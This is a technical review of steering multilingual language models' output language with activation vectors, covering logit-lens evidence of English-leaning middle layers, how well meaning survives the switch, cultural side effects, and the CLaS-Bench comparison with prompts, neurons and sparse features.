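I think *f* measures how far one contrast dominates the differences between languages, whereas *Multilingual Steering by Design* interprets it as shared alignment that supports fluent writing. If every language counts equally, the 21 vectors add up to zero, because each is one mean minus the average of the others. (With unequal amounts of text, a weighted sum is zero.) So they can't all point in roughly the same direction. When *f* is high, they must lie near one line, with some languages on each side or one outlying language opposite all the rest. For example, the vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and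 (−2, 0) have cosines of 1 or −1, and a single direction accounts for all of them, but the third points the opposite way from the other two. The rule may still find good layers, but for a reason the paper doesn't give.

### English-leaning middle layers

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) give an influential account of what happens between the early and late layers in *Do Llamas Work in English?* They studied three sizes of Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English. A typical prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), for the model to translate. They chose words that are a single token in both Chinese and English. They applied the output matrix after every layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there.

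In the first half of the layers, neither the Chinese word nor its English equivalent, "flower", had noticeable probability. Around the middle, the probability of "flower" rose sharply. The Chinese word overtook it later and dominated only in the last five layers or so. In the 70-billion-parameter model, layers 1 to 40 gave a nearly uniform prediction over the whole vocabulary, English dominated in layers 41 to 70, and Chinese dominated in layers 71 to 80. The pattern was the same when the model filled in a missing word in a definition, and when the language was French, German or Russian. The exception was repeating a Chinese word, where the Chinese and English probabilities rose together.

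Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers work with concepts that happen to lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones, not that the model translates into English, thinks, and translates back. They also measured how closely the hidden state points towards the output vectors of actual tokens, on a scale where a typical token scores 100%. The score stayed at around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Most of the hidden state in the middle layers therefore has no direct bearing on the next word, and the logit lens can't detect what it encodes. They add that their tasks are "toy-like" and that they have only initial evidence, from Mistral-7B, for models outside the Llama 2 family.

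Later work suggests that the lean towards English comes from the training data. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, used 166 words to compare Llama 2 with two Japanese models of the same size. Swallow is Llama 2 trained further on text that was 90% Japanese, and LLM-jp was trained on equal amounts of English and Japanese. When the task was in Japanese, the middle layers of Llama 2 still showed English, while Swallow's showed both languages and LLM-jp's showed mostly Japanese.

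Neither of the Japanese models, LLM-jp and Swallow, had trained much on Chinese or French. In LLM-jp, the middle layers leaned towards Japanese when the answer was in Chinese and towards English when it was in French. Swallow did not follow this pattern when translating between French and Chinese, and Zhong and colleagues could not explain why. Still, the LLM-jp result is hard to reconcile with the idea that all languages share a single neutral form in the middle layers.

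For 30 word pairs in Swallow, Zhong and colleagues also subtracted the hidden state at layer 26, where English was near its peak, from the one at the final layer, 40, and averaged the differences. Adding this average at layer 26 changed the most probable words there from English to Japanese. Unlike a mean-difference vector, which compares texts in two languages, this vector compares two layers of the same computation. The result shows that the late conversion is partly a constant addition, at least for these words, but they checked it only with the logit lens and did not have the model generate text from the shifted state.

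The account offers a possible explanation for the sweeps. An early push might make the prompt look as though it were written in French, and the model would then answer in French because it normally answers in the language of the question. A strong early push would also distort the words before later layers have worked out what they mean. A push in the middle could change the information about which language to write before the conversion happens. After the conversion, the hidden state already points to a particular word, and the vector would have to replace it with the right word in another language. A constant vector is badly suited to this because it raises all common words of that language regardless of content, which would explain the near-zero scores at the latest layer.

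The middle layers can only be "neutral" in a weaker sense than the word suggests. The classifiers in *CLaS-Bench* identified the language almost perfectly from layer 14 on. If the middle layers held no information about language, those classifiers should have failed, and a language vector added there should do little. Wendler and colleagues allow for this, saying that the middle states also carry information about the target language in directions that the logit lens misses. The two findings come from different generations of Llama, though, and nobody in these studies ran both the logit lens and a steering sweep on the same model.

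### Does a fixed push simply become weaker?

There is a less interesting reason why later layers might need more strength. Hidden states may get longer as each layer adds its output to them, and a vector of fixed length changes a long state proportionally less than a short one. Llama-type models rescale a copy of the hidden state to a standard length before each step of processing, so the relative size of the push is what a layer responds to. (Wendler and colleagues describe all hidden states as lying on one sphere for this reason. This is true of the rescaled copies, while the running sum itself has no fixed length.)

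If hidden states were five times as long at layer 20 as at an early layer, strength 5 there would be the same relative push as strength 1 earlier. This would explain both halves of the *CLaS-Bench* result, because the push would switch the language about as well and do about as little damage, even if the layers were equally modular. If the starting vector and each of the two additions per layer had equal length and pointed in unrelated directions, the hidden state's length would grow roughly with the square root of the number of terms in the sum. There are 9 terms after layer 4 and 41 after layer 20, so the state would be √(41/9), or 2.1, times as long. That would explain less than half of the fivefold increase in strength. But later additions could well be longer than earlier ones, which would make the growth larger.

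Length can't easily explain everything. If it were the only factor, a high enough strength would make any layer work, but in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* the latest layer failed at every strength tested, though even the highest may have been too weak. Liu and colleagues used mean differences at their natural length in multilingual BERT, and the last layers still tended to do best at strength 3. Fewer layers also remain to amplify a late push, so later layers would need more strength even if the hidden states never grew. To separate these causes, a researcher could divide the strength by the average length of the hidden states at each layer and repeat the sweep. If the curves for different layers then coincided, length would be the explanation. *CLaS-Bench* scales the vectors but not the strength, so its sweep can't show whether length is the cause.

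### Calculating the push for each token

Michaelov and colleagues avoid choosing one strength by calculating it for each hidden state. They train a linear classifier with weights *w* at each layer, and then move the hidden state *h* just far enough for the classifier to accept it as the target language. If the classifier's score is $w \cdot h$ and the required score is *z*, the smallest shift that works is

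$$\theta = \frac{z - w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

and there is no shift at all when the score is already high enough. Suppose that *w* has length 2 and the required score is 1. A token with a score of −3 needs a shift of length 2, and a token with a score of 0.5 needs a shift of only 0.25. A fixed strength of 2 would be right for one and eight times too strong for the other.

They tested this method on eight models with pairs among English, Spanish, Hindi and Chinese, without any instruction about the language. It did at least as well as the mean difference in most of the models and needed far less tuning. One setting worked for all eight models, whereas they tuned the layer and strength of the mean difference separately for each. The method adjusts automatically for the length of the hidden state because it calculates the push from the remaining distance. It depends on the classifier finding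 a direction that the model uses to choose its output language, which can fail, as happened with the Hindi axis.

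## How much meaning survives the switch

Even with a well-chosen layer and strength, a steered answer can be in the right language but worse than the unsteered one. It may get a fact wrong, miss the point of the question, contain a mistake in reasoning or read badly. A language classifier detects none of these problems. Testing accuracy on factual questions can detect wrong facts, and testing it on mathematics problems can detect mistakes in reasoning, but neither test depends much on how well the model writes. A judge model that scores relevance should detect an answer that misses the point, but it may not detect a plausible factual error. Bad grammar is the hardest to measure, because only a reader or judge who knows the language well will notice an understandable but ungrammatical sentence.

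*Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) measures language and meaning with a single score. It steers a model's answers to 500 English prompts and gives an output 0 if fastText classifies it as the wrong language. Otherwise, the score is the cosine similarity between the output's and the English prompt's embeddings from LaBSE, a multilingual model. This detects an answer on the wrong subject. But a question and its answer are not translations of each other, so a model that only repeated the question in French would probably score higher than one that answered it well. A correct answer and a wrong one on the same subject would also get similar scores.

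### Accuracy when the language stays the same

The best evidence on whether facts survive the switch comes from tests of ReCoVeR, which steers with differences between language means. Sterz and colleagues first tested a steered Llama 3.1 on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, translated into five languages.

| Language | No steering | ReCoVeR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.8% | 52.8% | 0 |
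| Spanish | 55.3% | 54.9% | −0.4 |
| Indonesian | 50.2% | 50.2% | 0 |
| Swahili | 38.3% | 38.6% | +0.3 |
| Chinese | 51.3% | 51.5% | +0.2 |

Accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points, and the average stayed at 49.6%, so the vectors did not stop Llama from understanding the questions or recalling the facts. However, the model only had to output the letter of the correct option, which is the same in German and Swahili. The vectors therefore had almost nothing to change in the output, and the test could not reveal grammatical errors. The vectors may also have been applied very weakly. For prompts and answers in the same language, the best strength for Llama was 0.05, the lowest in the study.

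MultiQ is a harder test because the model has to write its answer. GPT-4o judges whether the answer is correct. The table gives accuracy when the question and the answer are in the same language, averaged over five languages.

| Model | No steering | LSI | ReCoVeR | Trained ReCoVeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 64.4% | 52.8% | 61.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 61.8% | 51.0% | 62.7% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 2 | 38.5% | 34.8% | 38.3% | 47.4% |

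More than 90% of lines were in the right language in every case, so these differences almost entirely reflect content. LSI, the older method, lowered Llama's score by about 12 points and Qwen's by about 11. ReCoVeR lowered Llama's by about 3 points and left the other two models' scores roughly unchanged. The scores for each language are all multiples of half a point, which suggests 200 questions per language, or 1,000 in total. Llama would then have given 31 fewer correct answers with ReCoVeR, some of which could be chance, and 116 fewer with LSI, which is too many to attribute to chance.

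Sterz and colleagues believe that LSI does more damage because it changes only the entries of the hidden state that matter most for recognising the language. The result may be a combination of values that the later layers don't normally receive. They didn't test this explanation. It seems plausible, but the two methods also compute their vectors differently.

The averages hide large changes in individual languages. With ReCoVeR, Qwen gained 9 points in English and lost 9 in Chinese. Llama lost 6.5 points in English, where it hardly needed help. Training the correction on 4,400 instructions with answers raised Gemma's accuracy by about 9 points, but such training can improve a small model's answers in general, so this gain isn't evidence about language vectors.

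### Accuracy when the language changes

In the second MultiQ test, the prompt is in one language and asks for an answer in another. Sterz and colleagues report that steering improves accuracy on this test, raising Llama's average from 16.6% to 25.4%, for example. But a correct answer in the wrong language counts as wrong, and the unsteered Llama wrote only a third of its lines in the requested language, so accuracy could have risen even if the vector had damaged the content of many answers.

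Dividing accuracy by the pass rate gives a rough idea of how often an answer was correct when it was in the right language.

| Model | Steering | Pass rate | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | None | 33.1% | 16.6% | 50% |
| | ReCoVeR | 93.7% | 25.4% | 27% |
| | Trained ReCoVeR | 91.4% | 40.6% | 44% |
| Qwen 2.5 | None | 58.0% | 27.8% | 48% |
| | ReCoVeR | 88.1% | 32.1% | 36% |
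| | Trained ReCoVeR | 90.9% | 32.3% | 36% |
| Gemma 2 | None | 35.7% | 17.9% | 50% |
| | ReCoVeR | 76.1% | 27.4% | 36% |
| | Trained ReCoVeR | 83.0% | 29.4% | 35% |

The ratio fell in all three models, and by almost half in Llama. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the fixed vector makes the models give fewer correct answers.

The ratio of accuracy to pass rate isn't a true share, because the pass rate counts lines while accuracy counts whole answers. For answers in Swahili, the unsteered Gemma had a pass rate of 10.6% and an accuracy of 13.6%, so the ratio would imply that more than 100% of its Swahili answers were correct.

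The second reason is that steering changes which answers enter the calculation. The unsteered Llama may have followed the instruction mostly on easy questions, while the vector also pushed its answers to hard questions into the requested language. The ratio would then fall even if the vector damaged nothing. This effect would have to be strong, however. If steering spoiled none of the answers that Llama already got right, the additional 60.6 points of pass rate added 8.8 points of accuracy, which means only about 15% of the newly switched answers were correct. For Llama's answers in English, the ratio rose instead, from 8% to 35%.

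The trained version of ReCoVeR gives better evidence of a loss in Llama. On the same questions, its pass rate was almost the same as the fixed vector's, but its accuracy was 15 points higher. For answers in English, fewer of its lines were in the right language (79.5% against 98.7%), yet it got more questions right (53.1% against 34.9%). Llama could therefore answer many of the questions that it got wrong with the fixed vector. Training doesn't seem to have made Llama better at answering in general, since the trained version was slightly less accurate than the unsteered model when the language stayed the same. This argument applies only to Llama, because the trained and fixed versions had similar accuracy in Qwen and Gemma.

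Accuracy fell in some languages that the models know less well. Llama's accuracy in Swahili dropped from 22.2% to 13.1%, although its pass rate rose from 38.6% to 72.4%, and its accuracy in Basque dropped from 16.2% to 13.7%. Qwen's accuracy in Persian fell from 19.4% to 14.7%, although its pass rate rose from 55.9% to 97.2%. Since the scoring rule favours steering, at least some answers that were correct and in the right language must have become wrong.

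The simplest way to settle the question would be to have the judge score every answer for correctness regardless of its language, as Shafique and Marchisio do for mathematics problems, and to record the language separately.

### Summaries

Sterz and colleagues score the content of the CrossSum summaries by comparing each one with a reference, using ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, and BERTScore, which compares word embeddings. Both scores run from 0 to 1. Averaged over the four language pairs, ReCoVeR raised ROUGE-1 from 0.18 to 0.20 in Llama, from 0.19 to 0.21 in Qwen and from 0.17 to 0.20 in Gemma. BERTScore rose by 0.02 in Qwen and Gemma and did not change in Llama.

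A summary in the wrong language shares few words with the reference, so most of the gain in ROUGE-1 could come from the language alone. Steering Llama to summarise Spanish articles in French, for instance, raised the share of French lines from none to all and ROUGE-1 from 0.17 to 0.23, but left BERTScore at 0.69. BERTScore seems to depend so little on the language that even a complete switch doesn't change it, at least between two languages this similar.

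The pairs in which the unsteered model already used the right language are more informative, because steering can affect only the content. Llama's summaries of English articles were entirely in Spanish with or without the vector. ROUGE-1 was 0.29 both times, and BERTScore fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. The vector therefore did little harm to the summaries at this strength, although word overlap is too coarse to detect small factual errors.

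Results were again weakest for Swahili. Steering Gemma toward Swahili as it summarized Turkish articles raised the share of Swahili lines from 0% to 41%, but the summaries were no closer to the reference. ROUGE-1 stayed at 0.05, and BERTScore fell from 0.61 to 0.57.

### How steered answers go wrong

In an example from Sterz and colleagues, steering changed Llama's answer to a question about the nearest star from Proxima Centauri to the Sun. This would raise accuracy, but the vector was supposed to change only the language. The model may give different answers to this question in German and French even without steering. Asking the whole question in French would test that.

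The steered sentence, "Le prochain astre le plus proche de la Terre est le Soleil," is also poor French. It uses both "next" and "nearest", and "astre" means any celestial body, not just a star, so the literal answer should be the Moon. Most readers would still understand the sentence, and the language classifier would label it French.

In the other example, the model was asked in French to explain in German why helium balloons rise. The unsteered Llama answered in French, saying that helium is lighter than air and listing the gases in air. The steered model answered in correct German that helium is less dense than air, and defined density. Both explanations are right, but neither is a translation of the other. The unsteered answer also contains mistakes, such as "principiellement", which is not a French word, instead of "principalement" (mainly). The vector is therefore not always the cause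 of bad grammar in a steered answer.

Some answers mix languages within a line, which the line-level pass rate can miss. For languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, Sterz and colleagues also measured the share of words in the right script. When English prompts asked Llama to answer in one of six such languages, steering raised this share from 94.7% to 96.7%. When the prompt was already in the target language, the share fell slightly, from 98.4% to 97.7%. Steering therefore removes some stray words when the model has to switch languages, but may add a few when it doesn't.

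Repetition, the most obvious failure, is probably rare in the published results because Sterz and colleagues excluded the settings that caused it. A user who chooses the strength by pass rate alone could easily end up with such a setting, because a classifier would still label a page of one repeated French word as French.

### Language vectors that raise accuracy

A language vector can also improve a model's answers when the output language doesn't need to change. Kirtane and Huang give a model six solved examples in English, followed by a question in another language, the target language. Models usually do worse this way than with examples in the target language, but solved examples are hard to find in many languages. So the researchers add an English-to-target vector to the hidden states, which works best at the tokens of the English examples. This should make the later layers process the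 examples more like text in the target language.

The researchers tested three models on two sets of mathematics problems, MGSM and MSVAMP, and on XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The three tests cover 19 languages. The researchers split each test into three parts, using the first to compute the vectors, the second to choose the settings and the third to measure accuracy. For each language, they searched over six layers, four strengths and four choices of which tokens to steer. If no setting beat the unsteered model on the second part, they used no vector.

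| Test | Model | English examples | English examples with a vector | Examples in the question's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 65.9% | 68.2% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 69.0% | 71.8% | 73.2% |
| | Qwen 2.5 14B | 81.6% | 84.2% | 84.7% |
| XNLI | Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 64.3% | 65.0% |
| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.8% | 75.5% | 74.5% |
| | Qwen 2.5 14B | 72.7% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| MSVAMP | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8% | 68.6% | 70.1% |
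| | Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% | 76.7% | 77.7% |
| | Qwen 2.5 14B | 82.1% | 83.9% | 83.0% |

Accuracy rose in all nine cases. In Llama, the vector recovered 65% to 80% of the gain from examples in the question's language. Steering also beat a prompt with examples from several languages in seven of the nine cases. MGSM had only 84 test questions per language, but the gain in Llama is probably real. Across three random seeds, the average gain was 5.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.0 to 7.8.

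Kirtane and Huang also had Llama translate the English examples into the target language before answering. On MGSM, this gave an accuracy of 66.1%, practically the same as the vector's 65.9%. Translation added an average of 324 tokens per question, while the vector added none. This is good evidence that the vector can roughly replace translation for this purpose.

These results don't test whether the model writes well in the target language. On the mathematics problems, the examples contain English reasoning and the answer is a number, and on XNLI the answer is one English word. The results do show that the vector can preserve enough of the examples' mathematical content for the model to learn from them.

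Part of the accuracy gain is unrelated to language. On XNLI, a random vector chosen by the same search raised Llama's accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, about two thirds of the gain from the language vector. In the smaller Qwen model, the random vector reached 75.3% and the language vector 75.5%. On MGSM, random vectors gave Llama less than a third of the language vector's gain. On XNLI, the unsteered model may choose one label too often, so that almost any push in a suitable direction corrects some of its errors. In both French examples that the researchers print, the unsteered model had wrongly answered "entailment", but two examples are too few to confirm this explanation.

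The task used to compute the vector can also greatly affect accuracy. With the smaller Qwen model, vectors from MGSM worked as well on XNLI as XNLI's own vectors, but vectors from MSVAMP reduced accuracy on XNLI from 75.2% to 48.0%. If both sets of vectors contained only information about language, they should have had similar effects. The difference could also come from the strength at which the vectors were applied. In Llama, every language needed the highest strength on XNLI and mostly lower ones on the mathematics problems. If Qwen was similar, the researchers may have applied an MSVAMP vector at a strength far too high for it.

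Moving a question's hidden states towards English can also improve the answers. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, tested ten models on short factual questions that mix English with one of nine other languages. They scored answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the reference answer. The average score was 14.8 for questions in English, 11.3 for mixed questions with English grammar, 8.7 for mixed questions with the other language's grammar and 6.7 for questions entirely in the other language. The researchers then moved the hidden states of the non-English words towards the average hidden state of the English words in the same question, in the last 30% of layers. They report consistent improvements, with the largest for questions with non-English grammar.

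The direction is a small language vector computed from a single question, so it must also contain some of the question's content. In the paper's example, an English question asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, with the title in Korean. The English words mean "who wrote" and the Korean words name a book, so the difference between the two averages mixes language with meaning. A fixed vector computed from thousands of parallel sentences wouldn't have this problem.

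The scores also suggest another explanation for the losses in Swahili and Basque. If a model recalls fewer facts when it processes a question in a less common language, pushing it further towards that language could make its answers worse even if the vector contained only information about the language.

### Adding a culture along with the language

A Spanish vector may contain information about food and customs even when it is computed from parallel text, in which both languages describe the same things. The model learned Spanish from text about Mexico, Spain and other Spanish-speaking countries, so the hidden states that represent Spanish may also represent what people there eat and do.

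Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found that models often don't use their knowledge of a local culture unless the prompt names the country. When asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, GPT-4o answered orange, but it correctly answered green when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The researchers tested seven models with questions such as which of two names, one American and one local, is more likely "here". The models' rate of local answers was usually at least 10 percentage points higher when the question was in English with a sentence like "I live in Turkey" than when it was in Turkish without that sentence. The largest difference was 68 points, for Bengali in a small Aya model.

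Veselovsky and colleagues computed mean-difference vectors in Gemma-2-9B from pairs of questions. The two questions were either translations of each other or differed only in the sentence about where the user lives. Adding the vectors made the model choose local names, cities and customs more often, and a vector from one kind of question, such as names, also worked on others, such as cities. Researchers use the same kind of subtraction, translated minus English, to switch languages, though this study used only the last token's hidden state. A language vector can therefore change which facts a model gives by default.

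They also found preliminary evidence for a universal vector, which moves the answer towards the culture associated with the prompt's language. It seems to mean something like "use the local answer, not the American one", since a single vector for all languages can't contain specifically Turkish or Russian customs. Steered answers were also more varied and less stereotyped than answers to prompts that named the country, so the effect isn't necessarily a defect. A Turkish user may well want Turkish names in a story, but a user who wanted a plain translation would not expect the content to change with the language.

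*DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* tried to use this link to improve a model's knowledge of everyday customs in many countries. The competition's multiple-choice part has English questions, such as which sport men in Ireland most like to watch, with four answers that come from different countries. The team added language vectors at layer 26 of Qwen2.5-72B, with strength 1, and told the model in the prompt which region and language the question was about. The system answered 86.96% of the questions correctly and came 7th of 17 teams, while the winner scored 96.78%.

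The score alone doesn't show how much the vectors contributed, since the unsteered model may have done just as well. Later tests by the same team suggest that they contributed very little. The average gain across layers and prompts was less than half a percentage point. The largest gains for individual regions were about 1.5 points, and scores for other regions fell. As a control, the team added random vectors of the same length, which changed almost nothing when averaged over four draws. The language vectors had larger effects, some of them negative, so they do affect the model's answers about customs but don't reliably improve them.

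The prompt often mattered more. When asked for a popular snack at an amusement park in Azerbaijan, the model answered samsa to a plain prompt, but wrote a long sentence about pakhlava when the prompt named the region and language. The plain prompt often scored higher on such short-answer questions because the scoring compares the output with a list of short answers and can reject a long one even if it is correct.

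The experiment is a weak test of whether language vectors contain cultural knowledge. The questions often name the country, so the model already knows which culture to consider. The system also used the same Spanish vector for Mexico, Spain and Ecuador, so that vector can't distinguish between them. Some vectors didn't match the language of the region. The system used Kabyle, a Berber language, for Algerian Arabic, and Malay for Chinese speakers in Singapore. The team lists this mixing of language and culture as a limitation. The small gains therefore don't contradict the results of Veselovsky and colleagues.

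If the two are linked, the strength of the link could depend on the layer. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) computes one vector that steers the model towards English and another that steers it towards local culture, and measures the angle between them at each layer. Two vectors at right angles don't interfere directly, because adding one leaves the hidden state's position along the other unchanged. The vectors were closest to a right angle at layer 28 and clearly further from it at layer 20. Culture steering also worked best in the deeper layers.

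A language vector added at a late layer should change the cultural content of the output less than one added earlier. But steering the output language tends to fail in the last layers, so a researcher may have to accept some cultural change to get a reliable switch.

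## Mean-difference vectors compared with prompts, neurons and sparse features

The simplest alternative to steering with a mean-difference vector is to name the output language in the prompt. Other methods alter the model's activations while it runs, as mean-difference steering does, but they change different activations or use different statistics to find the direction.

### The alternatives

A prompt can request German output, with the request written in English ("Respond in German") or in German ("Antworte auf Deutsch"). Prompting needs no access to activations, so it also works with commercial models whose weights are secret.

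Neuron methods act inside a layer's feed-forward part, where each neuron produces one number per token. Some neurons are active mostly on text in one language. *CLaS-Bench* uses a method by Tianyi Tang and colleagues (2024), which measures how often each neuron is active in each language and selects those with low entropy, meaning that a few languages account for most of their activity. For example, a neuron active on 40% of German tokens and 1% of the tokens in each of three other languages has an entropy of 0.48 bits, because German accounts for 40/43 of the total. A neuron equally active in all four languages has an entropy of 2 bits. To switch the output to German, the method raises the activity of the German neurons in proportion to their average on German text, and it can also set other languages' neurons to zero. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues (2024) instead rank neurons by how well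 their activity predicts the language, then replace the activity of the best predictors.

Three other methods add a vector to the hidden state, as a mean difference does, but compute it differently. A probe is a linear classifier that separates the target language's hidden states from those of other languages, and its weights serve as the vector. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also looks for the direction that separates the languages best, and has an explicit formula:

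$$v = \Sigma^{-1}(m_T - m_O)$$

Here $m_O$ is the mean of the other languages, and Σ describes how much hidden states vary within a language. Dividing by this variation makes the vector good at detecting a language, but can make it bad at producing one. Suppose hidden states have two entries, and two languages' means differ by 4 in the first and by 1 in the second, with variances within a language of 16 and 0.25. LDA gives (4/16, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4), which points almost entirely along the second entry because that entry varies so little. A shift of length 5 in this direction moves a hidden state by 0.3 in the first entry and 5 in the second, compared with actual differences of 4 and 1, so the result resembles neither language. The mean difference, scaled to the same length, moves the hidden state by 4.9 and 1.2.

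*CLaS-Bench* applies principal component analysis (PCA) to each language separately. It subtracts the mean of the language's hidden states from each of them and keeps the 20 directions along which they vary most. At each token, it takes the part of the hidden state that lies along those directions, scales it to a fixed length and adds it to the hidden state. Subtracting the mean removes most of what distinguishes the language from others, so the 20 directions for German, for example, describe how German tokens differ from one another, not how German differs from English.

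With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can compute a mean difference on its features, the entries of its long and mostly zero list, or choose a few features that are active mainly in one language and add their directions to the hidden state. *Language Lives in Sparse Dimensions* needs no autoencoder, because it overwrites 400 entries of the hidden state itself. For each chosen entry *i*, the new value is

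$$h'_i = \alpha \, \mu_i$$

where μ is the target language's mean at the last layer. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, the other 3,696 keep their values.

### The ranking in CLaS-Bench

The 70 questions of *CLaS-Bench* come from a test set for the chatbot Vicuna and call for explanations, reasoning, opinions, creative writing and professional letters. The researchers translated them from English with Google Translate, and volunteers who were native speakers corrected the translations. For each method, the model receives every question in all 32 languages and answers each version in every target language, for a total of 71,680 answers. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

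| Method | Forcing | Relevance | Published score | Ordinary average of the 32 language scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 83.5 | 85.5 | 84.5 | 81.9 |
| Neurons | 80.2 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 77.9 |
| Instruction in English | 54.8 | 88.5 | 67.7 | 63.7 |
| Instruction in the target language | 53.5 | 90.4 | 67.3 | 65.4 |
| Probe | 34.0 | 85.2 | 48.6 | 41.5 |
| Mean difference on sparse features | 29.5 | 74.3 | 42.3 | 37.6 |
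| LDA | 13.9 | 79.3 | 23.6 | 21.0 |
| PCA | 48.6 | 8.9 | 15.1 | 14.1 |

The published score for Llama is the harmonic mean of the average forcing rate and the average relevance. The last column instead averages the scores of the 32 languages, which gives complete failures more weight. This lowers every method's score by 1 to 7 points but changes the order only of the two prompts, which were almost level. The published averages for the second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, are also averages of per-language scores, so the mean difference's 84.5 for Llama is not comparable with its 83.1 for Aya. When both are averaged by language, the method scored slightly higher on Aya.

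LDA and PCA were the two worst methods. LDA rarely changed the language but left most answers usable. PCA got nearly half of its outputs into the target language, but almost all of its text was useless. The high relevance of the answers produced by prompting is weak evidence of quality, because the judge's relevance rating does not depend on language and nearly half of those answers were not in the requested language.

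Scores for individual languages vary much more than the averages. The table shows 12 of the 32.

| Target | Mean difference | Neurons | Instruction in English | Instruction in the target language | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.6 | 96.2 | 60.4 | 76.6 | 92.3 |
| French | 96.4 | 96.5 | 66.8 | 66.6 | 89.7 |
| English | 95.9 | 98.8 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 95.7 |
| Danish | 90.1 | 53.7 | 80.6 | 47.7 | 35.8 |
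| Greek | 88.4 | 87.1 | 82.3 | 76.4 | 9.0 |
| Persian | 79.0 | 85.1 | 38.2 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Slovak | 77.7 | 65.9 | 83.5 | 52.9 | 31.8 |
| Swahili | 49.8 | 52.7 | 83.8 | 79.6 | 8.4 |
| Kazakh | 42.1 | 28.7 | 63.7 | 56.6 | 6.3 |
| Georgian | 32.9 | 27.4 | 80.3 | 67.9 | 6.1 |
| Maltese | 15.6 | 20.8 | 68.7 | 64.5 | 5.8 |
| Tibetan | 8.5 | 7.6 | 33.5 | 38.2 | 5.6 |

The mean difference scored above 90 in 19 languages. It beat the neuron method in 23, lost to it in eight and tied in Indonesian, but most of the differences are small. Danish and Norwegian account for 43% of the gap between the two averages. The neuron method finds overlapping neurons for languages in the same family, so perhaps steering towards Danish activates neurons it shares with Norwegian and Swedish, and the model writes one of those instead.

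### What a method that does nothing would score

A model that ignores all steering still has a forcing rate of 3.1%, because one question in 32 is already in the target language. With a relevance of 94%, about what Aya's answers get when steering has no effect, the score is

$$S = \frac{2 \times 0.031 \times 0.94}{0.031 + 0.94} \approx 0.06$$

A score of about 6 is therefore effectively zero. Several methods score exactly 6.2 in many languages, which means they had no effect. The probe's 6.1 for Georgian and the mean difference's 8.5 for Tibetan are similar failures. LDA's scores of 0.0 for German, Hindi and Indonesian are probably missing data, since the list of forcing rates has no entry for these three.

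The 7.1 for English prompts is also close to this floor. A forcing rate of 3.7% is 83 of 2,240 answers. Seventy of the questions were already in English, so the instruction "Respond in English" switched only about 13 of the other 2,170. This is odd because English is the model's strongest language, and the same model followed "Respond in German" more than half the time. When the target is English, the instruction written in English and the one written in the target language are the same sentence, so the two prompts count as one test here.

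Llama's failure to answer in English when asked seems to be real, not a language classifier error. In one example in *CLaS-Bench*, Llama receives a Korean question with a request for English and answers in Korean. Sterz and colleagues also found that Llama seldom followed requests for English in prompts written in other languages. But the researchers tried only one wording, and a more explicit one might have worked much better. Leaving English out of the ordinary average reduces the mean difference's lead over the English instruction on Llama from 18 to 16 points, so the mean difference still ranks higher.

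### Where prompts work better

On Llama, the mean-difference vector averaged 30 for Tibetan, Maltese, Georgian, Kazakh and Swahili, and the English instruction averaged 66. For the other 27 languages, the vector averaged 92 and the instruction 63. A prompt did better than the vector in only one of these languages, Slovak.

In four of the five languages, the vector mostly failed to switch the language. Its forcing rate was 4.5% for Tibetan, 8.7% for Maltese, 21.3% for Georgian and 32.3% for Kazakh. In Swahili it switched about half of the answers, but relevance fell to 48.0%. The English instruction got 91.9% of answers into Georgian and 95.8% into Swahili, with relevance of 71.2% and 74.5%, so Llama can write in Georgian and Swahili when asked. In Tibetan and Maltese, the instruction often produced the right language but poor content. The Tibetan answers earned only 22.6% of the possible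 relevance points.

All five languages have little or moderate amounts of training text. One strength and one layer were used for all 32 target languages, and the settings that work best on average may not suit these five. Increasing the strength alone would probably not help in Swahili, where relevance was already low. The vectors for these five may also contain more than language, since models tend to split words in such languages into many fragments.

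Prompts worked best on Aya-Expanse-8B, where the English instruction averaged 90.2, the instruction in the target language 88.9, neurons 84.2 and the mean difference 83.1. The English instruction beat the vector in all 32 languages except English and Tibetan. The claim in the abstract of *CLaS-Bench* that the mean difference "consistently outperforms all other methods" holds only for Llama. Cohere trained Aya to follow instructions in many languages, so a vector has much less to correct.

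The vector also did badly on Aya in some well-covered languages. Forcing was 60.5% for Slovak, 68.8% for Danish and 70.0% for Norwegian, but over 94% for most languages of comparable size. One printed answer that was meant to be in Slovak contains the phrase "neobyčajný hudební zážitek" (an unusual musical experience), whose first word is Slovak and second is Czech. The vectors of related languages are similar, so the model probably mixes two of the languages, and the classifier may choose the wrong label.

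### How the researchers chose the settings

For each method that changes activations, the researchers tested a range of layers and strengths and reported the best setting. They don't mention a separate set of questions for this sweep, so they probably chose the settings on the same 70 questions they used for the final scores. With 71,680 answers per setting, chance can't inflate an average by much, but the settings may work better on these questions than on new ones.

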